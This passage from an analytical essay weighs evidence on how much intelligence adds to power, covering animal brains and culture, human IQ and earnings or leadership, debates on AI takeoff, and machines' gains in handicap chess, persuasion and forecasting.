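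Brains have also had mixed effects on survival. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione et al., 2022) compared 50 mammal species that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago with 291 living species. For their body size, the survivors had brains 53% larger after adjusting for differences between the main groups of mammals, such as carnivores and primates, and 14% larger after fully correcting for how closely the species were related. Body size mattered much more. It explained 81% of the variation in which species survived, and adding brain size raised this only to 84%.

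Today a larger brain seems to raise a mammal species' risk of extinction. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) examined 474 living species. Those with larger brains have longer pregnancies, nurse their young for longer and have smaller litters, so their numbers recover slowly when people hunt them. After accounting for slow breeding, the paper found no further effect of brain size across mammals as a whole, but among primates larger brains were also directly associated with greater risk.

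In 2016 the biologist Eric Abelson reported that living mammals with relatively large brains are more likely to be endangered, according to Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*. UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes his later finding that over the previous 40 million years, doubling brain size considerably reduced the odds of extinction for most carnivores but made little difference to the largest tenth. The value of a large brain therefore depends on the environment, and humans largely created the environment in which large brains have become a burden.

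Brain size is only a rough measure of intelligence, so these studies may understate the benefits of intelligence. Even so, we would not predict cities by extrapolating their modest trends to a brain of human size. Either the returns to intelligence increase sharply somewhere above the chimpanzee level, or humans acquired another advantage that other animals lack.

### What apes and small children can do

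Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or using a stick to reach a reward. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution an adult had just demonstrated. The chimpanzees and the children both got about 68% of the physical tests right. On the social tests, the children scored about 74%, while the chimpanzees and orangutans each scored about 35%.

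If humans were simply cleverer in every way, the children should have done better than the chimpanzees on both the physical and the social tasks. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because all the testers were human, which probably helped the children on the social tasks. It also doesn't explain why adult humans understand the physical world so much better than adult chimpanzees do, because adult humans have both more mature brains than the children and years of learning from other people.

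*Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal et al., 2012) compared chimpanzees and children on a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the solution to the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. Among eight groups of three- and four-year-old children, five had at least two children who reached it within two and a half hours. The children copied each other, explained what to do and shared their rewards, which the chimpanzees hardly did.

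These experiments suggest that humans are unusually good at learning from each other. Learning from others is itself a cognitive task, so the results suggest which part of intelligence contributed to the gap between humans and other animals, but don't show that intelligence contributed little.

Animals without a human brain gain very little from human culture. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes adopted a newborn chimpanzee named Viki and raised her at home like a child. After years of training she could say about four words, including "mama" and "cup". Speech is an unfair test because chimpanzees have poor control of their voices. Other apes have learned more than a hundred hand signs, but none has learned school arithmetic or how to read a manual.

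### Henrich's case for culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the best-known argument that human power comes from cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that people pass on and add to over generations. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes European explorers who were stranded where local people lived comfortably. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 after weeks of eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate safely because they knew how to prepare it. The explorers had not learned the whole method, and human intelligence wasn't enough for them to work it out in time.

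Commenters in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarize more of Henrich's evidence. Most people can learn to use Arabic numerals, but few would have invented them. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory and in some games where the best strategy is to act at random. Some small, isolated societies lost complex technologies such as boats. Henrich also thinks culture changed our bodies. Once people knew how to cook and grind food, they needed smaller guts to digest it and could support bigger brains, which let them learn more.

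Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Silberberg and Kearns reported in 2009 that people matched a famous chimpanzee on the memory test once they had practised as he had. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological record doesn't support a general link between population size and technological complexity. The stranded explorers had only weeks to learn what the locals had worked out over many generations. Their deaths show that inventing a way of life takes a long time, but human minds did invent it, while chimpanzees have invented very little in millions of years in the same forests.

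One commenter goes further than Henrich and claims that humans and chimpanzees have virtually the same individual intelligence, on the grounds that a child who grows up without human culture behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. Such children are poor evidence because severe neglect harms a developing brain, and some of the families may have abandoned their children because of an existing disability.

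Putting the cases together gives a rough comparison of brains and culture:

| | Little accumulated knowledge | Modern human knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee's brain | Wild chimpanzees, confined to tropical Africa | Viki, with a few words |
| Human brain | Early humans, who spread over most of the world | People today, who dominate it |

A human brain gave a considerable advantage even when there was little to learn, and it gives an enormous one now, as we would expect if intelligence and knowledge multiply each other's effects.

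### A threshold that a species crosses only once

If humans owe their lead over other animals to having started to accumulate knowledge, their history may be weak evidence about minds more intelligent than ours, because that start can happen only once. Yudkowsky discussed this objection in 2013 in a long series of points and counterpoints.

He concedes that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, so the moon landing exaggerates what a single human brain adds. One could reply that even chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. But no single human brain discovered electricity and learned to use it either. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking over centuries. If no similar inventions remain, the large returns to human intelligence were mostly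 a one-time gain.

Yudkowsky answers that humans may have only just crossed this threshold, and could be 1% of the way over it rather than 99%. People can describe a skill to each other but can't transfer it whole. AIs might be able to, which would make them like thousands of telepathic Einsteins.

Even so, the remaining 99% might matter less than the first 1%. Yudkowsky imagines a population of 100 million whose achievements depend on its largest accumulation of thinking. To put simple numbers on this, suppose that each person supplies one unit of thinking and can also use a share c of what everyone else supplies. In a population of N, the accumulation is

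1 + c·(N − 1)

| Population | Share of others' thinking that each can use | Accumulated thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

A thousand people who can use 1% of each other's thinking accumulate more than 100 million people who can use none, but a thousand people who share perfectly accumulate much less than 100 million who share 1%. Among the 100 million, going from no sharing to 1% multiplies the accumulation by a million, while going from 1% to 100% multiplies it by only a hundred. But the second step adds 99 million units and the first adds only a million. So whether AIs could repeat the human leap by sharing knowledge perfectly depends on whether we compare ratios or added amounts.

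Yudkowsky then asks why, if speech or writing was the decisive threshold, the printing press and the later Industrial Revolution seemed to bring even greater returns. This is good evidence that people in 1450 were not yet near the limit of what they could gain by sharing knowledge. But printing did not make anyone's brain better, so its effects show the returns to better communication rather than to smarter individuals.

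Humans may also have crossed a threshold of abstraction. Unlike chimpanzees, for instance, they can represent the number thirty-seven. Yudkowsky considers whether human-level abstraction is enough to understand every technology worth having, a more practical version of the earlier idea that humans can already think anything thinkable. He admits that people seem able to grasp all the future technologies they can imagine. That is weak evidence, though, because people would fail to imagine a technology beyond human understanding.

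Yudkowsky summarizes the case against his own view as the possibility that the "Big Marginal Return on humans over chimpanzees" came mostly from large numbers of people sharing knowledge above a threshold of abstraction. If so, very little of the gap would be due to better brains, and we would have no reason to expect an AI to gain as much over humans. The word "marginal" is misleading here, because the gap is a return over an interval.

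Yudkowsky answers that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new gains keep coming. He is willing to believe that hominids crossed thresholds. He is less willing to believe that such a young species is already 99% of the way over one, rather than 10% or 0.03%, and he is extremely sceptical that all the big thresholds are in the past. Humans still can't add brain tissue at will, rewrite their own mental machinery or carry out a very long chain of thought without mistakes.

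This is a reasonable answer to someone who is sure that no leap remains, but it doesn't show how much power any of those missing abilities would bring. A new and striking ability can still be worth less than language was.

### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives another reason to doubt that AI will advance as abruptly as humans did. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring, and for most of the history of apes, skill at building up technology wasn't one of them. Traits that aren't being selected for can change suddenly when conditions change. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately make their systems more useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise much more steadily.

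In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, divides this argument into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along. To test this, Ngo asks whether some simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. That seems likely, since evolution turned apes into humans by small steps. The second claim is that AI developers will keep pursuing whatever makes their systems more capable. This is plausible for capabilities they can measure, but they could overlook one whose value nobody has yet noticed.

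In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued instead that chimpanzees can't build a nuclear power plant because their intelligence isn't general enough, and that no amount of selection for usefulness would have made up for that. Evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either, but selecting them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other produced brains general enough to build reactors.

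That explains well why humans can do so many things their ancestors never did. But language models became commercially useful while they were still far worse than people at most intellectual work, which fits Christiano's expectation better. His argument is about how suddenly AI will gain power, and AI could still become very powerful by gaining it steadily.

Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021) argued about thresholds more directly. Ngo had once been convinced by the argument that AIs would progress rapidly because humans had done so by the standards of evolution. He changed his mind because he came to think that a sharp shift to culture was part of the cause and that AI training wouldn't contain one. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages that humans lacked. Human brains can't merge or grow on demand, but developers might run more and more of an AI, which he compared to communication between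 humans "but squared". Ngo objected that it was difficult to give a trained network more computing power while it was running. That objection was fair in 2021, but models that reason before answering can now use far more computation on a hard question than on an easy one.

Yudkowsky also thought Ngo was drawing the wrong lesson from culture. He said that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that AI's development looks smooth only because we don't yet know how it will go. He thought we should guess that it will contain some strange thresholds too.

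Ngo's best reply was that people will fill the gaps in AIs' abilities. Culture was a sharp threshold for our ancestors because they had no other intelligent species to learn from. If they had, they would have developed more gradually. An AI that can do nine tenths of a job can be useful because a person can do the rest, so learning to do the last tenth needn't transform the world suddenly. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He expected AIs to have little effect on the economy until they could do without human help, at which point people would no longer make the change more gradual.

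Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. Evolution produced brains that each had to learn from scratch. Each brain took billions of learning steps for every step evolution took, and its knowledge was lost when it died. Progress was bound to speed up once one generation could build on what the last had learned. Pope argues that AI training has no such waste to eliminate, so we shouldn't expect the same jump. Language models also start with a huge stock of human writing. One commenter in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that someone with today's methods and computers in 1950 might not have got much out of them, because there was no internet to supply training data.

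Another commenter infers that AIs can't be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, since a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, and AIs could only accumulate it faster. But being faster could be enough. A third commenter imagines that someone who woke up for one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual would soon be lost, and an AI could put people in that position without a new kind of thinking.

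### From one large step to the next

Suppose we give chimpanzees a power of 1 and humans a power of 1,000, and place them one unit apart on a scale of intelligence. The slope between them must have reached at least 999 somewhere, because otherwise power couldn't have risen so far. But the steep part may have ended before the human level. Many curves pass through the same two points:

| Shape of the curve | Chimpanzee | Human | One unit beyond human |
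|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off after a threshold | 1 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Straight line | 1 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
| Multiplies by 1,000 at each step | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The human lead rules out the idea that intelligence brings a whole population little power, since chimpanzees couldn't have used our knowledge if we had given it to them. But it doesn't show which row of the table is right. Choosing the last row because the first step was so large assumes that the ratio stays constant, and choosing the first row assumes that we are already past the steep part of the curve.

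The first species to build a civilization is probably only just clever enough to do it. Yudkowsky thinks humans are also only just clever enough for science. He told Ngo that if only the least able tenth of humanity had existed, they might have taken a very long time to invent it, or never managed it. If so, humans are near the start of a range where being a little smarter should help a lot.

However, crossing a threshold can bring most of the benefit at once, just as a key that barely fits a lock still opens the door fully. If accumulating knowledge was like that, a species barely smart enough to start could already have most of the benefit, and a smarter species might mainly accumulate knowledge sooner. If instead extra intelligence still brings large gains above the threshold, at the human level, smarter people should achieve much more than others who have access to the same knowledge.

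## What differences in ability between people can show

People in the same country can draw on much the same knowledge, so comparing them should show how much a little more intelligence adds. Grace thinks it adds little. She observes that the big differences in power between people don't seem to come from intelligence, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She also says that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

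### Income and wealth

That figure appears to come from research by Jay Zagorsky of Ohio State University, since the university's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) gives the same range. Zagorsky used a survey that had followed a representative group of Americans since 1979. He compared the income and wealth that 7,403 of them reported in 2004 with their scores on a military aptitude test. Each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year, or about $6,000 to $18,500 for 30 points. Zagorsky's *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (2007) gives $234 as the lower figure, which would raise the bottom of Grace's range to about $7,000.

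A study at Ohio State University found no clear link between intelligence and wealth, and clever people didn't reliably avoid money trouble. Among people with an IQ of 75 or below, 7.7% had reached the limit on a credit card. The share was 12.1% at an IQ of 90, 5.4% at 115, and higher again above that.

So a clever American seems to be only moderately better off than an average one. But Zagorsky's estimate holds other factors constant, which can hide part of the benefit. If a woman earns more because her intelligence got her into medical school, comparing her only with other doctors leaves out most of that gain. A fixed sum per IQ point also can't show whether returns diminish, because it treats every point as adding the same amount.

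### Ability among top earners

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) matched the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on the cognitive test they had taken for compulsory military service. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but average ability stopped rising above about €60,000 a year, at one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of about 115). The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

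Luck could produce the plateau in cognitive ability among top earners even if intelligence still raised earnings at that level. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a model that Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published in 2012. Simulated people of varying skill go through a series of trials in which each success makes the next more likely. Very skilled people do well, but moderately skilled people are much more common, and some of them reach the very top through a run of early luck.

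Suppose that 10 brilliant people each have a 50% chance of reaching the top, and 1,000 fairly clever people each have a 2% chance. On average, 5 brilliant people and 20 fairly clever ones get there. Four fifths of those at the top are only fairly clever, even though being brilliant makes success 25 times as likely. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people at a given income, but the return to intelligence depends on the average income of people at a given ability.

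Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, compared Finnish men's scores on military tests with their earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. His strictest sample contained 336,000 men. Average scores rose with earnings, and average earnings rose with scores, without levelling off in either case. The top 1% of earners scored, on average, at the 80th percentile of the test. That was 12 percentiles above men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who scored only 8 above men at the 80th. Average earnings rose fastest near the top of the ability range. Finnish records replace each wage in the top 1% with the median for that group, so he could not measure the relation among the very highest earners.

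He then worked with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg on a larger study of over 350,000 men each in Finland and Norway. According to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the relationship was steepest at the top in both countries. Almost no men with very low scores were among the top earners, while some men with high scores earned very little. We would expect this if high earnings require a fair amount of intelligence but also other things.

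Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that rich Swedes may take more of their income as capital gains, which wage records miss, or that future top earners there may have taken the test less seriously. But in all three countries, the average top earner scores only about one standard deviation above the middle, which is far from genius.

### Chief executives and politicians

Pay is a poor measure of power, so it helps to look at people who run companies. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer combined Swedish military test results with company records for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom were chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) earned more than 99.9% of men and scored higher than 83% on cognitive ability. He also scored higher than 92% on an interview that assessed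 traits such as initiative and emotional stability, and was taller than 74%.

Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as men outside the best-paid professions, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for cognitive ability, interview score and height. Cognitive ability predicted who became a chief executive of any company about half as strongly as the interview score did. By the same calculation, an extra centimetre of height mattered about as much as 0.9 IQ points.

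The median can again mislead, because there are so many more ordinary people than very clever ones. The Swedish test sorts men into nine grades. From the figures that Adams and colleagues give, we can work out how likely men in different grades were to run a large company:

| Cognitive grade | Share of all men | Share of large-company chief executives | Chance compared with the average man |
|---|---|---|---|
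| 1 to 6 | 75% | 31% | 0.4 times |
| 7 | 13% | 31% | 2.4 times |
| 8 | 8% | 21% | 2.6 times |
| 9 | 4% | 17% | 4.3 times |

A man in the top grade was about ten times as likely to run a large company as a man in the bottom six grades. There is no sign that a higher grade stopped helping. However, the sample seems to contain only about 150 such executives, so the last row is based on roughly 25 men.

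Small differences in ability can also be worth a lot in a large company. Adams and colleagues cite a theory that companies compete for talent for this reason. A decision that raises the value of a business by 1% adds $1,000 to a shop worth $100,000 and $100 million to a company worth $10 billion. The return to a chief executive's intelligence therefore depends on the size of the company.

Grace says that elected politicians are only slightly smarter than average. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) gives a more favourable picture of politicians in Sweden. The study identified over 200,000 people who ran for national or municipal office between 1982 and 2010, and used military test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Ability rose at every step from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Mayors and members of parliament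 were as far above average as people in elite professions. Politicians also scored higher than their own brothers, so family privilege can't fully explain their scores.

Even here, though, ability doesn't always rise with power. Swedish members of parliament score higher on ability than mayors, although mayors run services that account for much of the economy. Dal Bó and colleagues report that people commonly see the job of mayor as more influential than an ordinary seat in parliament.

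### Barak's argument from leaders

Boaz Barak argued that simulated minds would speed up science, but he is more doubtful about the value of extra intelligence in leadership. He reasons that if more information processing still helped at human levels, people with far more of it than average should have a distinct advantage as chief executives and leaders. He concludes that they don't, because chief executives are only about one standard deviation above the mean in intelligence. He guesses that being three standard deviations above the mean rather than two helps a mathematician a good deal more than it helps a chief executive.

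But how clever should we expect leaders to be if intelligence does help? Suppose that ability follows the usual bell curve, and that each extra standard deviation multiplies a person's chance of becoming a leader by the same factor. If leaders are a small part of the population, their average ability, in standard deviations above the mean, is

k = ln(factor)

If leaders have an average IQ of 115, then k = 1, and each standard deviation of IQ multiplies the chance of becoming a leader by about 2.7. Someone with an IQ of 145 is then 20 times as likely to become a leader as someone with an IQ of 100. For leaders to average 145, each standard deviation would have to multiply the chance by 20, and the person with an IQ of 145 would be about 8,000 times as likely to lead. An average of 115 is compatible with a large advantage from intelligence. The formula slightly overestimates how many leaders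 come from the top of the range. It predicts that 23% of Sweden's large-company chief executives would be in the highest grade, but the actual figure is 17%.

Barak could reply that the biggest companies can afford almost anyone. There are enough people with an IQ above 145 to fill every top job, and companies mostly choose someone else. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues consider one possible reason, which is that many of the smartest people think the pressure and uncertainty aren't worth the money. However, Adams and colleagues found about 18,000 men in management careers with a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. That is more than 100 times the number of such jobs, so a lack of willing candidates can't be the whole explanation.

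Companies may therefore gain more from someone who negotiates better or knows the industry than from someone with 15 more IQ points. That would support Barak's claim about marginal returns in this job, but it wouldn't show that the total return is small, because few companies would let someone in the bottom tenth of ability run them.

### Differences within the top 1%

If returns vanished at high levels of ability, the cleverest one in a thousand would achieve no more than the cleverest one in a hundred. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is the best-known test of this. The psychologist Julian Stanley began it in 1971 by giving American children of about 12 a university entrance exam designed for 17-year-olds. An ordinary school test can't distinguish among the most able children, because they all get nearly everything right. Camilla Benbow, David Lubinski and others have followed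 the participants for decades.

Even within the top 1%, higher scores in childhood predicted more doctorates, scientific publications and patents. The top quarter of the group was several times as likely as the bottom quarter to publish in science and engineering. In 2008 Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow compared people who held similar degrees, and those with higher scores still produced more publications and patents, so admission to better universities probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The children may also have differed in ambition, so the study can't prove that ability alone made the difference. But it is strong evidence against the idea that more intelligence is useless above some fairly ordinary level.

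Invention in the general population follows a similar pattern. According to Terviö, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that about 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those who scored below the median.

Comparing incomes can understate what intelligence achieves, because pay depends on how much of the benefit a person can charge for. Grace notices that writers, actors and comedians sometimes become very successful by displaying their cognitive skills, while scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich or famous. She argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategic action, using it should pay at least as well as showing it off. But comedians can sell tickets, while mathematicians can't charge people for using their theorems. In 2004 the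 economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers.

She may not have much power either, for the reasons about authority and trust that Patel gives.

### A short stretch of the curve

All these studies compare humans with one another, and humans may occupy only a short stretch of the curve relating intelligence to power, so the studies may show only the curve's local slope. Suppose that people range from 97 to 103 on some scale of intelligence, with the average at 100. On one curve, power is always ten times intelligence. On another, power is zero up to an intelligence of 97 and rises by ten units for each point after that.

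| Intelligence | Power on the first curve | Power on the second curve |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 970 | 0 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 103 | 1,030 | 60 |

The cleverest person has 60 units more power than the least clever on both curves, so a study that measured only this difference couldn't distinguish the curves. Yet the total return for an average person is 1,000 on the first curve and 30 on the second. On the first curve, the cleverest person has only about 6% more power than the least clever, so differences between people can look trivial even without diminishing returns.

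Grace disputes that the human range is short. She says the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The distance from random moves to amateur play is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points, according to guesses on a chess forum. By those guesses, the human range is anywhere from a bit shorter than the range below it to five times as long. She adds that computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but didn't play at world champion level until 1997.

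Chess players differ enormously in skill. Each 400-point gap in Elo rating multiplies the odds of winning by ten, if we ignore draws, so a gap of 2,000 points means odds of 100,000 to one. But Elo measures results, which depend heavily on practice. A keen beginner can gain 1,000 points in a few years without becoming any cleverer in general. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined many studies of chess players and found a correlation of only about 0.24 between skill and reasoning ability, so reasoning ability accounts for about 6% of the variation in skill. The wide range of human chess skill therefore mostly reflects what people have learned about the game.

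The computers' progress doesn't settle the matter either. Developers took forty years to get from amateur to champion level with the machines and methods they had, which measures the return on their investment rather than a distance in intelligence. Random play is also a high starting point, because a program that moves at random still follows the rules, which no chimpanzee knows.

Grace is right that the claim that human intelligence spans a short range needs separate evidence, since nobody has a scale that measures the distances between a chimpanzee, an average person and von Neumann. IQ doesn't measure them because it only ranks people against each other. But a wide range in human performance wouldn't support the claim that intelligence matters little. If greater ability explains why some people perform vastly better than others in a field, as it may in mathematics, the returns to intelligence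 in that field are large.

### Returns to a nation

Since other people receive most of the benefit of an invention, intelligence could be worth much more to a country than to the person who has it. In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones argues that it is. One extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages for an individual, but one extra point in a nation's average score is associated with about 6% higher income per person. At those rates, a 15-point difference would mean 16% higher wages for an individual and about 2.4 times the income per person for a nation.

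Jones suggests several reasons besides invention. People with higher scores tend to save more, which gives workers in general better equipment. They cooperate more in experiments where the same players meet repeatedly, and they may vote for better economic policies. In some work, one person's mistake ruins what everyone else has done, so each worker gains from careful colleagues.

The national figures are much less reliable than the individual ones. Many come from a collection by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who sometimes relied on small, unrepresentative samples and filled in missing countries with estimates from their neighbours. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa at about 82, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. Wicherts and colleagues also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as in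 Europe. Even if the scores were accurate, the direction of cause would be uncertain, because richer countries have better food, health care and schools, all of which raise test results.

Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann instead used international school tests, which have larger and better samples. Across about 50 countries, they found that countries scoring one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster. But most of the growth they measured had happened before or during the years of testing. In a 2017 paper, Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye compared scores with growth in the years that followed and found a much weaker relationship.

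## What machines that exceed humans have gained so far

Machines now match or beat the best people in several fields. We can look at what the extra ability has brought in those fields to learn what a mind beyond the human range would gain, which we can't learn by comparing people with each other.

### Chess

Ordinary games between people and chess engines stopped being informative long ago, because an engine that already wins nearly every game can improve a great deal without winning many more. But if the engine starts without one of its pieces, it can lose again, and we can measure how much material its better play is worth.

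Most of the recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project whose engine has special versions for handicap games. Around 2015, the best engine was about level with an average grandmaster in blitz (games of a few minutes each) if it started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes a slower match at the same handicap against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, in which Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, later lost a blitz match at this handicap by 14 to 2. Leela also beat him by 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook, and drew a match of even faster games when it started without its queen.

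People do much better against chess engines when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on games in which each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Starting without a rook, the engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, and performed like a player rated 2321. In blitz at the same handicap, against players from the world's top 50, its performance rating had been 2909. The extra time probably explains most of the difference, although many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings.

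In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore its engine over 30 blitz games in which the engine started without its queen and the player without a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14 (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

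A full army is worth 39 points by the usual piece values. The table shows which opponents should be about level with the engine at each handicap, based on the project's results and estimates.

| Engine gives up | Share of its army | Time limit | Opponent who should be about level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 8% | Long | Strong grandmaster (2600) |
| A rook | 13% | Long | International master (2400) |
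| A queen for a knight | 15% | Blitz | Grandmaster (2600) |
| A queen | 23% | Blitz | Nearly an international master |

Against a strong grandmaster with plenty of time, the machine's far better play makes up for starting without about a twelfth of its material. The project estimates that a missing knight is worth about three pawns at the start of a game and a missing rook about four, so one more pawn of handicap lowers the rating of an evenly matched opponent by about 200 points. If that rate held, the world's best players, rated a little over 2800, would need a handicap of only two pawns to play the machine evenly.

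When both sides start with equal pieces, the chess engine wins nearly every game, which is as large a return as chess allows. Its skill looks much less overwhelming when the opponent starts with more pieces. A perfect player with an extra rook would never lose, so the engine also depends on its opponent's mistakes. Nobody in Jerusalem beat the engine while playing at less than 97% accuracy, which measures how little each move worsens a player's position.

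Gains continue in handicap games, and the project expects faster progress there than is possible in ordinary chess. Some of the recent progress came from exploiting human weaknesses rather than from playing better chess in general. The handicap versions avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated, because people then make more mistakes.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is more relevant to power than skill at chess, because people who change their minds may vote or spend differently. Early evidence suggested that AI was already near a ceiling on persuasiveness. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) tested single written messages and found that the leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller.

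Conversations were more persuasive than single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling the computing power would add half a point, and adding ten points would take about two million times as much.

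This is a steeply diminishing return on computing power, but other methods also improved persuasion. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of their later training. That is more than the 3.2 points Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn.

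Unlike the work above, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, again in written conversations about British policies. The human persuaders were ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

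| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Elite debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than ordinary people, and AI exceeded the debaters by a larger margin, 4.6 points. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

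The AI's advantage over debaters came mostly from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation and the fast one made 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well across all groups, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

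Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If each further tripling added the same amount, the next four points would take over 100 claims, and people may not be willing or able to read that many. Extra claims therefore bring diminishing returns, and the reader's attention limits how many can help.

AI also raised more real money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity raised it by 7 pence. But after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation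 decision.

A lead of a few points could still decide a close election if enough voters had such conversations shortly before they voted. However, the participants were paid to talk about politics, for a median of 14 minutes. A campaign has to find voters who will do this without pay, and a more persuasive model doesn't necessarily make that easier.

### Forecasting

Forecasting contests can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitical questions. The website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. The questions cover politics, business, science and other subjects. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

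| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the remaining gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. The best bot outranked the other six, but because it was the best of 274, its rank probably reflects luck as well as skill.

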